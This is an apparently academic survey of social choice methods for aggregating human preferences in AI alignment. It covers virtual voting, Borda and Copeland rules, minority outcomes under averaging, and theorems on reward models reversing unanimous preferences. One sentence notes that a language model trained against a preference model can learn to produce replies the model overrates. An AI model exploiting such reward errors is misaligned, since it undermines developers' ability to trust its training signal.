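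Borda count, plurality (which counts first places) and Copeland's method (which counts how many rivals each option beats by majority) all meet these conditions. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, an option with a higher average worth always swap-dominates one with a lower average worth. The option with the highest score under the averaged weights is therefore a winner under all three rules, and the fourth step needs only a weighted sum.

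*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extended the result to weaker kinds of dominance, based on majorities and on positions in the rankings. For several standard probability models, these also lead to the same winner. When the votes are unrestricted, they can lead to different winners, as majority rule and Borda count did in the earlier example with five respondents.

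The rules agree when applied to the averaged model, but they may not agree on the respondents' own votes. Once D is added, no reply swap-dominates all the others in the three people's rankings. Majority rule, plurality and Borda count all happen to choose D from those rankings, but they all choose A from the averaged model. Averaging replaced the three people, who disagree with each other, with one imaginary voter whose answers vary at random. The theorem removes the need to choose a voting rule for that voter, but it doesn't establish that the voter represents the three people.

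To measure what averaging loses, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner from the individual Moral Machine models. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. Both choices are predictions, so high agreement does not show that either matches what people would choose.

The score also depends on how decisive the individual models are, because each vote is a probability. If we treat Ana, Ben and Chloe's weights as Thurstone-Mosteller weights, their chances of preferring D to A are 0.21, 0.66 and 0.58. The average is 0.48, so A narrowly wins the full vote, and the averaged model also chooses A. If all three answered more consistently, with weights three times as large, the chances would be 0.01, 0.88 and 0.73. The average would then be 0.54, so D would win the full vote, but the averaged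 model would still choose A.

### Errors in the predicted votes

Keeping the individual models again requires choosing a voting rule. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues asked which rules give the same result on predicted votes as they would on people's true preferences.

Kahng and colleagues describe prediction errors with the Mallows model. Statisticians usually use this model for many noisy reports of one correct ranking, but here each respondent has their own true ranking. The probability of predicting a particular ranking is proportional to φᵏ, where k is the number of pairs it orders differently from the true ranking and φ, between 0 and 1, measures the noise. Guessing the order of each pair separately, with a 1/(1 + φ) chance of being right, and starting again if the guesses form a cycle gives the same probabilities. With three replies and φ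 at 0.25, the prediction correctly orders two replies that are adjacent in the true ranking 80 percent of the time, and the top and bottom replies 91 percent of the time.

Mistakes between neighbours can overturn a majority. Suppose 55 percent of a large population rank A, B, C and 45 percent rank B, C, A, so a majority prefers A to B. In the larger group, A and B are neighbours, and a fifth of the predictions reverse them. In the smaller group, they are at opposite ends, and only 9 percent do. The predicted share preferring A to B is therefore

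0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.48

and the predicted majority favours B. The other two majorities keep their direction, so the predicted votes form the clear ranking B, A, C instead of A, B, C, and every majority-consistent rule must return it. Adding respondents only makes the mistake more certain. Kahng and colleagues use the same construction, with longer rankings, to prove that no majority-consistent rule is robust to these errors, even when every true majority is large.

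In this example, Borda count orders the options B, A, C with both the true and the predicted rankings. The average scores for A, B and C are 1.10, 1.45 and 0.45 with the true rankings, and 1.07, 1.32 and 0.61 with the predicted ones, so the gaps shrink. A prediction error usually moves an option by only a few places, which changes its Borda score slightly, and over many respondents the total becomes predictable.

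Kahng and colleagues prove more generally that if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the predicted votes fail to preserve their order with probability at most εⁿ, where n is the number of respondents and ε is any positive number chosen beforehand. The required gap grows as ε shrinks and as predictions get less accurate. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, reversals quickly became rare as the true gap widened.

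The proof assumes that errors are independent across respondents. Models that share a list of features can easily break this assumption. If the list omits whether a reply warns about asthma, every predicted vote may be wrong in the same direction, and Borda count will add up the mistakes. Robustness also does not settle the old dispute between Borda count and majority rule.

Another weakness of Borda count is that changing the list of options can reverse the order of two options that stay on it. Noothigattu and colleagues give the example of two equally common rankings, x, u, v, y, w and y, w, x, u, v. Among all five options, x wins with 6 points to 5 for y. Without u and v, y wins with 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. The averaged model avoids this problem because its score for an option does not depend on the alternatives.

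### Food donations in Pittsburgh

Kahng and colleagues developed this theory for a working system. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, collects surplus food from shops and other donors and has volunteers drive it to organizations such as food pantries. Staff had to choose among hundreds of possible recipients for each donation. They often chose for convenience, and 20 percent of the organizations got 70 percent of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, built a virtual vote to recommend recipients. The voters were donors, volunteers, charity staff and employees of recipient organizations.

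The features included travel time, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood, and the number of weeks since the recipient's last donation. Lee and colleagues chose them from factors that stakeholders had mentioned in earlier interviews. They left out each organization's type and address because these might hint at the clients' race, age or gender and so bias the answers.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 randomly generated comparisons, and 13 of them later answered 50 to 100 more to retrain their models. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, giving points to each feature. Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees, but linear models predicted best.

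Of the 23 participants who began, 15 finished. Each then compared two models of their own views, one learned from their answers and one built from their scoring rule, without knowing which was which. They saw graphs of both models and every test case in which the models' answers differed from each other or from the participant's. Lee and colleagues report that ten chose the learned model and five chose the rule-based one.

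Fourteen participants have complete results on 50 new comparisons. The learned models correctly predicted between 56 and 94 percent of each participant's answers, with a mean of 83 percent, while the participants' own scoring rules averaged 78 percent. The learned model was more accurate for ten participants and the scoring rule for three, with one tie. For one participant, the learned model was barely better than chance, at 56 percent, while the scoring rule reached 80 percent. Kahng and colleagues report an average accuracy of about 90 percent for the system, somewhat higher than the learned models' average on these new comparisons.

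Lee and colleagues caution that many participants had built the learned model last, so it reflected their most recent thinking, which had shifted as they worked on the problem. A person may therefore have no fixed true ranking against which to measure a prediction's error. The study also shows a practical advantage of individual models, since people can inspect their own predicted votes and reject a model that misrepresents them. They can't check a group average this way, because disagreeing with it doesn't show that it is wrong.

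Virtual voting also allowed some people's votes to count for more than others'. All but one participant thought that voting power should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46 percent to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organizations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors, so the three staff members had about 15 votes each out of 100. The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues relied on employees of the recipient organizations to speak for them, partly because the people receiving the food generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked.

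For each donation, every model ranks all the recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve, with each one's Borda score and separate average ranks for staff, recipients, volunteers and donors, which show where these groups disagree. In a test on past donations, the system sent more food to recipients in greater need than human dispatchers had, without longer journeys. This is evidence that the collective policy served the charity's aims, but it doesn't establish that the participants would have voted as their models did.

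### What averaging leaves to a minority

The charity's participants could at least see whose preferences prevailed. Averaged weights don't show this. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how averaging affects a minority. They consider two groups, each with members who all agree, and the smaller group makes up a share α of the population. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1, and γ is the angle between the two arrows in degrees. Assuming new pairs of options differ in every direction equally often, the groups disagree on a fraction γ/180 of them.

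The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows, at an angle δ from the majority's, where

tan δ = α sin γ / (1 − α + α cos γ)

The average differs from the majority on a fraction δ/180 of all comparisons, and in each of these it matches the minority. The average therefore matches the minority in a fraction δ/γ of the comparisons on which the two groups disagree.

If 30 percent of people are in the minority and the arrows are 90 degrees apart, tan δ is 0.3/0.7, so δ is 23.2 degrees and the minority's share of wins is 23.2/90, or about 26 percent. At 150 degrees, tan δ is 0.15/0.44, so δ is 18.8 degrees and the share falls to 18.8/150, or 12.5 percent.

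| Angle between groups | Comparisons in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |

The minority's share is always below 30 percent, and it shrinks as the groups move further apart, which is when the minority has the most to lose. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's, and the result still points in the majority's direction.

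However, this does not justify predicting individual votes and letting the majority decide each pair, because the minority would then win nothing. Feffer and colleagues find the same when taking the median of each weight instead of the mean. Borda count can sometimes help the minority when there are more than two options. In the earlier example, it elected B, the favourite of only two of the five respondents.

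The result also depends on giving both groups arrows of equal length. In a fitted Thurstone-Mosteller model, people who answer more consistently get larger weights, and so longer arrows. With the two arrows at 90 degrees, the minority would win 45 percent of disputes if its arrow were twice as long as the majority's, and 13 percent if it were half as long. Averaging unscaled weights therefore gives more influence to people whose answers are more predictable, whether or not they care more about the outcome.

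The minority fares worse if people misreport their preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always report weights that cancel the minority's influence completely. In the 90-degree case, the majority does this by reporting an arrow turned 25 degrees further away from the minority's. If the two groups reach a state where neither could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups' preferences are almost directly opposed, no such state exists. This manipulation requires knowing the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average, so it is a more realistic worry for a charity whose stakeholders have seen one another's models than for a website with a million anonymous visitors.

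One remedy is to pick a person at random and follow that person's model. A 30 percent minority then wins 30 percent of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. Feffer and colleagues note the old objection that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't picked.

### Sharing out many decisions

A minority can also get a proportional share without a lottery if the voting rule is applied to a series of decisions together. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies several such rules. In each round, voters approve one or more options and the rule selects one.

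Under the Method of Equal Shares, for example, every voter starts with a budget of 1, and each decision costs the number of voters divided by the number of rounds. An option's supporters share its cost, and the option that costs its supporters least per head wins. If seven voters always oppose the other three over ten rounds, each decision costs 1. The majority pays a seventh of a unit per voter for each decision, so it wins the first seven rounds and then runs out of money. The minority wins the last three rounds, and so gets 30 percent of the decisions however far apart the two groups' preferences are.

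Chandak and colleagues prove a guarantee for any group that has, in every round, an option all its members approve. Under this method, at least one member approves a share of the decisions as large as the group's share of the voters, rounded down to a whole number of decisions. The method needs the number of rounds in advance. Another rule, Sequential Phragmén, does not, but it guarantees only that some member approves each decision in the group's share, not necessarily the same member each time.

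One study tested the rules on data from Moral Machine. Each person had given too few answers to be modelled individually, so the researchers trained a model for each of 197 countries and counted each country as one voter. They also trained a combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. In each of 100 rounds of 100 options, every country's model approved its favourite option.

The combined model chose the same option as ordinary approval voting, which picks the option with the most approvals, in 84 percent of rounds. It seems to have learned to favor the largest bloc, even though its training data represented all countries equally. Under five rules designed to be proportional, satisfaction was much more even across countries, and the least satisfied quarter did better.

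Chandak and colleagues picked options on which countries strongly disagreed, because randomly drawn options usually produced similar preferences across countries. The choice of method may therefore matter a great deal for a contested minority of dilemmas but little for the rest. Satisfaction was also predicted by the same country models that produced the votes. And because each country had only one model, the views of people who disagree with most of their compatriots were lost before the voting began.

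Fairness between groups can lower average satisfaction, since approval voting always maximizes the number of approved decisions, but the loss may be small. Chandak and colleagues also used ballots from US elections to test proportional approval voting, which counts a voter's first approved decision as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and maximizes the total. It made outcomes more equal than approval voting did, with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

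These rules suit a charity that allocates food every day and can favour different recipients at different times. They are harder to use for training a language model. Under the Method of Equal Shares, the choice between two replies depends on how much of their budgets people have already spent, so one reply can win early in the series and the other can win later. A reward model has to give each reply a single score, so it ranks the two the same way every time.

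## Fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons

Developers usually fit one reward to everyone's pooled answers instead of modeling each person separately. If each option's score can vary freely, this fit respects unanimity, meaning that when everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets the higher score. This follows from the short proof of the Borda result for free scores. If the scores share parameters, the fit can violate unanimity.

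### Free scores give a Borda count

Suppose n respondents each compare every pair of options once, and each option y has a free score r(y). Raising r(y) slightly changes the Bradley-Terry loss at the rate

n × (sum over other options z of P(y over z)) − (number of comparisons that y won)

At the minimum this rate is zero, so the model predicts exactly as many wins for y as y really had, and that number is y's Borda count. To compare options, define

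f(t) = n × (sum over all options z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − r(z)))))

The sum includes y itself, which adds n/2, so y's Borda count is f(r(y)) − n/2. Since f is the same rising function for every option, an option with more Borda points always has a higher score. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace its central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

The ibuprofen example confirms this. With only three replies, A, B and C, two weights can produce any score differences, so the linear reward was as flexible as giving each reply its own score. A scored 1.145 above B and 2.29 above C, which gives it chances of 0.759 and 0.908 of being preferred to them. Adding these chances and multiplying by the three respondents gives 5.0 predicted wins for A, which matches its Borda count of 5.

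It follows that the fitted scores respect unanimity. If every respondent prefers A to C, each of them gives A one point for beating C and one for every option that C beats, so A has more Borda points than C and a higher score. If one option wins every comparison, no finite scores minimize the loss, but fitting then increases the winner's lead without limit, so the winner still ranks first.

Like Borda count, Bradley-Terry fitting is also sensitive to which other options are in the data. In the earlier example with five respondents, B beats A by 7 points to 6 only because C is in the data. If the data also contain a paraphrase of C that everyone ranks just below it, B wins by 12 to 9. Language models can write many paraphrases, so the fitted ranking may partly reflect how often each answer was reworded. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies in crowded regions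 of the feature space, although someone must still decide which replies count as close.

### Scores that share weights

Ge and colleagues introduced linear social choice, a model for studying what happens when options share parameters. It assumes that each respondent ranks options by a weighted sum of known features, as in the ibuprofen example, with no ties. An aggregation rule takes everyone's complete ranking and must return a feasible ranking, meaning one that a single set of weights could produce.

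Most rankings are not feasible. A linear reward that ranks A above C must also rank D above B, and one that ranks A above D must also rank C above B. Ana, Ben and Chloe's rankings follow the same pattern. Linear rewards can produce only 8 of the 24 possible rankings of the four replies. For a fixed number of features, the number of feasible rankings grows at most as a power of the number of options, far more slowly than the number of all rankings.

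Unanimity is always achievable in this model, since copying any one respondent's ranking is enough. Ge and colleagues nevertheless proved that a large family of fitting methods can violate it. These methods choose weights that minimize the sum, over all answers, of

ℓ(score of rejected option − score of preferred option)

The theorem applies if ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. This includes the Bradley-Terry loss and the hinge and exponential losses common in machine learning. For any such loss, there are options and respondents for which the best linear reward reverses a unanimous preference. The rule also fails pairwise majority consistency, even though the majority ranking is feasible. More data would not help, because the rule already uses every respondent's full ranking.

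The proof starts with three options, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority ranks them a, b, c, and everyone else ranks them in reverse. If the majority is two-thirds, the best Bradley-Terry scores are 0.94, 0.47 and 0, which require weights of 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second.

Next, Ge and colleagues add a near copy of each option. The copies of a and b have slightly less of the first feature. The copy of c, called c′, is at (−ε, ε/2) for some small ε. The minority dislikes the first feature, so it prefers c′ to c. The majority likes the first feature but cares much more about the second, so it also prefers c′. When ε is small enough, the copies hardly change the fit, and the weights stay close to 0.47 and 0. The reward therefore ranks c above c′, even though everyone prefers c′.

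Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report a correctable error in the weights used in the published proof. The proof gives the majority weights of (1, 1), which would put c′ below c. With weights of (1, 4), c′ is worth ε and c is worth 0, and the rest of the majority's ranking is as the proof requires, so the theorem still holds.

### How the fit sacrifices a shared preference

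Hollender and Kraiczy isolate the cause using a single respondent, whose preferences are trivially unanimous. The respondent's weights are (0.5, 1), and the options are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The respondent values these at 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and so ranks them a, c, b. They then fit a linear reward by Bradley-Terry loss, but require its weights to have length 1 (their squares sum to 1).

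| Weights | Loss from a over b | Loss from a over c | Loss from c over b | Total | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.000, 0.004), the best fit | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.698 | 1.322 | a, b, c |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.693 | 1.495 | a, then b and c tied |
| (0.447, 0.894), the respondent's own direction | 0.494 | 0.496 | 0.691 | 1.681 | a, c, b |

The best fit puts c and b in the wrong order, although the respondent's own weights, scaled to the permitted length, would order every pair correctly. Any weights that put c above b have a loss greater than 1.495.

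Because c and b are so close, their comparison adds between 0.686 and 0.700 to the loss whatever the weights are, while each comparison involving a can change the loss by about 1. Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as a lead grows, even after the order is right, so the fit uses nearly all the permitted length of the weights to widen a's lead. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on length to a budget. If that limit were above about 7.5, widening a's lead further would reduce the loss so little that the best fit would put c above b.

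The same weights score new options, so an error of little more than a hundredth of a point between b and c can become much larger. An unseen option at (−1, 1) differs from b in the same direction as c does, but a hundred times as far. The respondent would value it 0.5 above b, but the fitted reward puts it 0.996 below.

Disagreement among respondents can have the same effect as an explicit limit on the weights. When people disagree about a pair, giving either option a much higher reward increases the loss, so the disputed comparisons together keep the weights small. With their length limited, the weights then depend mainly on frequent comparisons and on pairs whose features differ greatly. A pair whose features differ only slightly may have little influence even if everyone prefers the same option, as with c and c′.

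A simple test determines whether a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those between unseen options. Provided there is some change all respondents would welcome, the reward passes exactly when its weights are a sum of nonnegative multiples of the respondents' weights. This also follows from Farkas's lemma. The weights fitted to Ana, Ben and Chloe's answers, 2.29 and 3.44, are in the same proportion as the 0.4 and 0.6 assumed for Chloe, so that reward cannot reverse any preference the three share. In practice, developers cannot apply the test directly because they don't know the respondents' weights.

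### More flexible rewards

A more flexible reward can have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy studied polynomial rewards, which can use powers and products of features as well as the features themselves. They proved that for any fixed degree, the best polynomial reward can still violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Their proof assumes that the loss is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. Bradley-Terry loss meets all these conditions.

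Their counterexample has two features, x and y, and three respondents. Two care only about x and one only about y, so nobody minds having more of either. The options are arranged so that the respondents agree about only one pair. All three prefer the option at (δ, δ) to the one at (0, 0), where δ is positive but so small that the two options almost coincide. The positions of the other options allow only one polynomial of the permitted degree to match the best possible scores. That polynomial is −x − y, which falls as either feature rises, so the fitted reward puts (0, 0) above (δ, δ).

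Hollender and Kraiczy also proved that unanimity can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The result holds for any fixed width of at least 2, with some finite limit on the size of the parameters, and again needs only two features and three respondents.

These theorems fix the size of the model first and then construct data on which it fails. The polynomial construction uses 8 options for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The network construction uses 27 options for width 2 and 1,683 for width 10. For width 4,096, it would need about 100 billion, although a smaller counterexample might exist. If the set of distinct options is fixed first, a large enough polynomial or network can assign them any scores. The Borda argument then applies again and shows that unanimous preferences within the data are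 preserved, but it does not constrain the scores of unseen options.

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, when these use fixed embeddings. A proof would show only that each architecture fails on some data set, not that it often fails on ordinary data. The existing proofs also assume that training reaches the exact minimum, whereas developers often train the embedding along with the reward and stop early. The theorems therefore show that a low loss and a flexible model do not guarantee unanimity, but not that any particular large reward model violates it.

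How much this matters also depends on who counts as a respondent. Hundreds of people rarely share a preference unanimously, and one person's slip is enough to break unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy are mainly interested in training where written principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness replace people. There, a violation means that a reply that is worse on every principle gets the higher score. They also prove that suitably balanced comparison data restore unanimity for linear rewards.

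### Why counting only majorities is not enough

Another possible repair is to fit the reward to majority verdicts instead of individual answers. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects already reduce the answers on each pair to a majority label. With free scores, the proof above still works if majority wins replace individual wins, so the fitted order is Copeland's, which ranks options by how many others they beat by majority.

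For linear rewards, Ge and colleagues proved that this change guarantees pairwise majority consistency whenever the majority ranking is feasible, but does not guarantee unanimity. No rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair and returns a feasible ranking can always respect unanimity.

Their counterexample has five respondents and nine options described by four features. One option, the all-rounder, scores 0.2 on every feature. Each of the other eight is a specialist, which scores either 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. Each respondent cares mainly about one feature, so they rank the specialist that scores 1 on it first and the all-rounder second. No specialist is the favourite of a majority, so the all-rounder beats every specialist by majority.

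No linear reward can rank the all-rounder first. Its score is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is at most 0.8 times the largest absolute weight. One of the specialists in that feature scores the full absolute weight, so it ranks above the all-rounder. A rule that uses only majorities therefore has to pick a specialist without information about how many people like it.

Ge and colleagues show that, whichever specialist the rule picks, five respondents could have produced the same majorities while all preferring the all-rounder to that specialist. For example, if the rule puts the specialist in the first feature on top, the respondents' favourites might have been the specialists in the second, third, third, fourth and fourth features. Groups in which someone favours the first specialist produce the same majorities, so the rule cannot avoid the mistake.

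### Leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues' own repair reads unanimous preferences as well as majorities. They call it leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and it builds a ranking from the top down:

1. List every pair on which all respondents agree. The final ranking must respect all of these.
2. Give each option its Copeland score, the number of other options it beats by majority.
3. Take the option with the highest Copeland score and check whether some set of weights ranks it first while respecting the unanimous pairs. If none does, try the option with the next highest score, and so on.
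4. Fix that option in first place and repeat the search for second place, then third, until every option has a position.

Each check solves a linear programme for weights that give every required winner a lead of at least 1. The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks an option first whenever a majority of respondents do, and a first-place option stays first if a respondent moves it up their ranking.

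The rule can require heavy computation, since m options may need m(m + 1)/2 checks, or about two million for 2,000 options. It also requires knowing which pairs everyone ranks the same way and which option the majority prefers in each pair, and most preference data sets have too few answers per pair to establish either. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these facts from samples or first predicting each person's full ranking, as virtual voting does.

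Another weakness of the rule is that it can return the same ranking for two groups separately but a different one when they vote together. Ge and colleagues also studied an alternative without this problem. It chooses the feasible ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, and it satisfies pairwise majority consistency but can violate unanimity.

The main limitation for new options is that the rule determines only a ranking, which many sets of weights can produce. In the ibuprofen example, leximax Copeland returns A, B, C. Weights of 5 for detail and 6 for caution give that order, and so do weights of 5 and 8. Both sets put the new reply D above A. But the near-empty reply G scores 24 under the first set, below A's 26, and 32 under the second, above all the other replies. The guarantees cover the options that respondents ranked, but G's position depends on which weights the software returns.

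### Letting options depart from the weighted sum

Leximax Copeland also depends on people really ranking options by weighted sums. If no set of weights respects all the unanimous pairs, the rule cannot even fill first place. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption by giving every option in the data its own correction, which they call slack:

score of c = weighted sum of c's features + slack of c

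Their first method is a single linear programme that minimizes the total absolute slack. For every majority preference it keeps, the preferred option must outscore the other by at least a chosen margin η, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. If there are majority cycles, the method first sorts the options by how many majority contests they lost and drops the preferences that contradict this order. This removes all cycles without dropping any unanimous preference. The programme always has a solution, and the resulting scores respect unanimity and pairwise majority consistency.

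An unseen option has no slack, so only the weighted sum can score it, and minimizing the slack does not necessarily produce good weights. Nasipuri and colleagues show this with four options whose single feature has values −3, −2, −1 and 60. One respondent ranks the option at −1 first, then those at −2, 60 and −3. The solution with the least slack uses a negative weight, which reverses four of the six preferences, whereas a positive weight would reverse only two.

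A second method therefore also penalizes the weighted sum for every pair it gets wrong or separates by too little. It minimizes

total slack + λ × (sum over pairs of the amount by which the weighted sum falls short of η)

Raising λ generally reduces the number of reversals by the weighted sum and increases the slack. In the four-option example, setting λ to 30 makes the weight positive.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both methods on data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They drew 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in all, and described each statement by 768 features from a sentence encoder. They dropped the slack and measured the share of majority preferences, including unanimous ones, that the weighted sum alone reversed. Linear Bradley-Terry reversed 17.51 percent and the second slack method 1.39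 percent. This is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or about 92 percent of the reversals, though Nasipuri and colleagues call it a 16.12 percent reduction.

They also repeated the test after compressing the features. The table gives the percentage of preferences that each method reversed.

| Features | All majorities, Bradley-Terry | All majorities, slack method | Unanimous only, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous only, slack method |
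|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| 200 | 24.4 | 22.1 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 250 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 20.5 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| 768 | 17.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

These figures are direct evidence that linear rewards reverse unanimous preferences on real data, although unanimity is fairly common in groups of only five. With 150 to 500 features, the slack method reversed more unanimous preferences than Bradley-Terry did. A likely reason is that it gives a three-to-two majority the same importance as a unanimous preference, while Bradley-Terry counts every vote. The slack method uses only the direction of each majority, so Ge and colleagues' result about majority-only rules applies to its weighted sum.

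The large improvement at 768 features is weak evidence about performance on unseen options, because the researchers measured reversals on the same statements they had used for fitting. Each question contributes three independent differences between its four statements, 1,500 in all. With 768 adjustable weights, a method may match many of these preferences without learning anything that applies to new statements. The comparison may also be unfair to Bradley-Terry. Both methods had to keep each weight between −1 and 1, but the slack method needed leads of only 0.00001, while Bradley-Terry fitting favors much larger ones.

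### Doing without a single score

All these repairs still give each option a single score, so none can represent a majority cycle. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes fitting a small set of rewards instead, so that the share of rewards that score one reply above another matches the share of people who prefer it. Three rewards that rank the replies A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B would reproduce the two-thirds cycle exactly, and each could score new replies. On real preference data, small sets of rewards matched the observed vote shares more closely than any single reward could, with little gain beyond about six rewards.

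A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two replies and predicts the chance that a person prefers the first, without giving either reply a score. It can represent the two-thirds cycle, which Dong and colleagues showed that no single reward can fit, and it can also compare two replies that nobody has seen. But it has more to learn, since 100 replies have 4,950 pairs and only 99 independent score differences.

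Predicting a cycle does not decide which reply to give. Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed, solve this by choosing at random with carefully set probabilities. Let M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

average of M(y, z) ≥ 0, with y drawn from p and z drawn from q

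No other way of choosing a reply, random or not, would then beat it on average.

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer C to A. The maximal lottery picks A a quarter of the time, B half the time and C a quarter of the time. Against a rival that always picks A, it loses by 0.2 when it draws B and wins by 0.4 when it draws C. B comes up twice as often as C, so the average is zero. The average is also zero against a rival that always picks B or one that always picks C.

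If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, even if each majority is only 51 percent. In the ibuprofen example, it would always pick D from A, B, C and D.

Maximal lotteries also respect unanimity, meaning they never pick an option if everyone prefers another available option to it. If a lottery gave such an option any probability, moving that probability to the preferred option would produce a lottery that beats it. This argument relies on people's actual preferences, and the guarantee can fail when a learned model's predictions for new replies don't correspond to any possible set of rankings, as may happen.

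Nobody can list every reply a language model might write, so Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to the language model itself. It looks for a model whose replies have the best worst-case chance of being preferred to those of any rival:

choose π to maximize the minimum over rivals π′ of P(π over π′)

In practice, the developer trains the model against opponents based on its own earlier versions. A penalty usually keeps it close to the original model.

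Halpern and colleagues report that this approach also gives a better welfare guarantee. Suppose each respondent values every reply between 0 and 1 and contributes one anonymous comparison. Their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores equal to β times these values, so a larger β means more consistent answers. When β is large, the worst-case distortion of a maximal lottery is about β/2, and no method using the same data can do better. Picking the reply with the highest Bradley-Terry score, with each reply's score fitted separately, has a worst-case distortion of at least about β, and possibly up to order β². Nash learning keeps its guarantee when a penalty keeps the model near the original, provided the model is compared only with others that stay equally close.

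These guarantees assume that the preference shares are correct. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out that the collected comparisons usually cover only a small part of the possible prompts and pairs of replies. Outside that part, the data do not directly constrain the preference model, and a language model trained against it can learn to produce replies that the preference model overrates.

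## Choosing which comparisons to collect, and from whom

The failures described so far arise from how a developer fits a given set of answers. The developer usually also decides who answers, how many questions each person gets and which pairs of replies they see. These decisions can change the ranking of new options even when people's preferences and the fitting method stay the same.

### Unanimity in every direction

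Unanimity over unseen options, as Hollender and Kraiczy define it, is a condition on directions of change in the features. If every respondent would welcome a change in direction x, the reward must rise along x:

if wᵢ·x > 0 for every respondent i, then w·x > 0

Here wᵢ are respondent i's weights and w are the fitted ones.

Hollender and Kraiczy then prove that ordinary fitting can meet this requirement on an ideal data set, in which comparisons point in every direction equally often and all have the same length, and every respondent answers all of them without mistakes. A linear reward fitted to such data respects every unanimous preference, as long as at least two respondents have different directions. The loss must also be convex, bounded below and never decreasing, with a positive slope at zero, and the Bradley-Terry loss meets these conditions.

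The proof starts from one respondent's share of the loss. When directions are spread evenly, this share depends only on the length of the fitted weights and their angle to the respondent's own weights, and it falls as the angle narrows. If the reward under some weights w fails to rise along a direction x that everyone welcomes, then adding a suitable amount of x to w and rescaling gives weights of the same length at a smaller angle to every respondent's. This lowers everyone's share of the loss, so w cannot be the best fit.

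At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the average change that people chose must equal the average change that the model predicts they will choose. The changes one person prefers fill half of all directions, centred on that person's weights, so by symmetry their average points along those weights. The average predicted change likewise points along the fitted weights. The fitted weights therefore point along the average of everyone's weights, after each person's weights are scaled to length 1.

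With the weights assumed earlier, the scaled arrows are (0.99, 0.11) for Ana, (0.39, 0.92) for Ben and (0.55, 0.83) for Chloe. They average (0.65, 0.62), so a point of detail counts slightly more than a point of caution, and A ranks above D. The fit to the original nine answers ranked D above A. The same three people answered honestly both times, but the change in questions reversed the ranking.

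Two of the three prefer D to A, so the evenly spread questions cause a majority reversal here. The majority in this group always agrees with Chloe, so pairwise majority consistency requires the fitted weights to point in exactly the same direction as hers. They point 12.5 degrees away, so they contradict the majority on 12.5/180, or about 7 percent, of comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that every strictly convex loss of the kind described above fails this way for some groups.

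They doubt that violating majority consistency is a fault. If 51 percent of people share one set of weights and 49 percent share another, majority consistency requires the result to follow the larger group entirely, and to switch entirely to the other group if two percent of people change sides. A compromise may be preferable. In an earlier conference abstract, Hollender and Kraiczy wrote that uniform data "exactly recover the axiomatic guarantees" for broad classes of loss. The November 2026 text limits this claim to unanimity and adds the condition on length.

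### When some comparisons are longer than others

That condition is necessary. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case in which directions are evenly spread but lengths are not, and the fitted reward decreases under a change that everyone wants. The following numbers use their construction.

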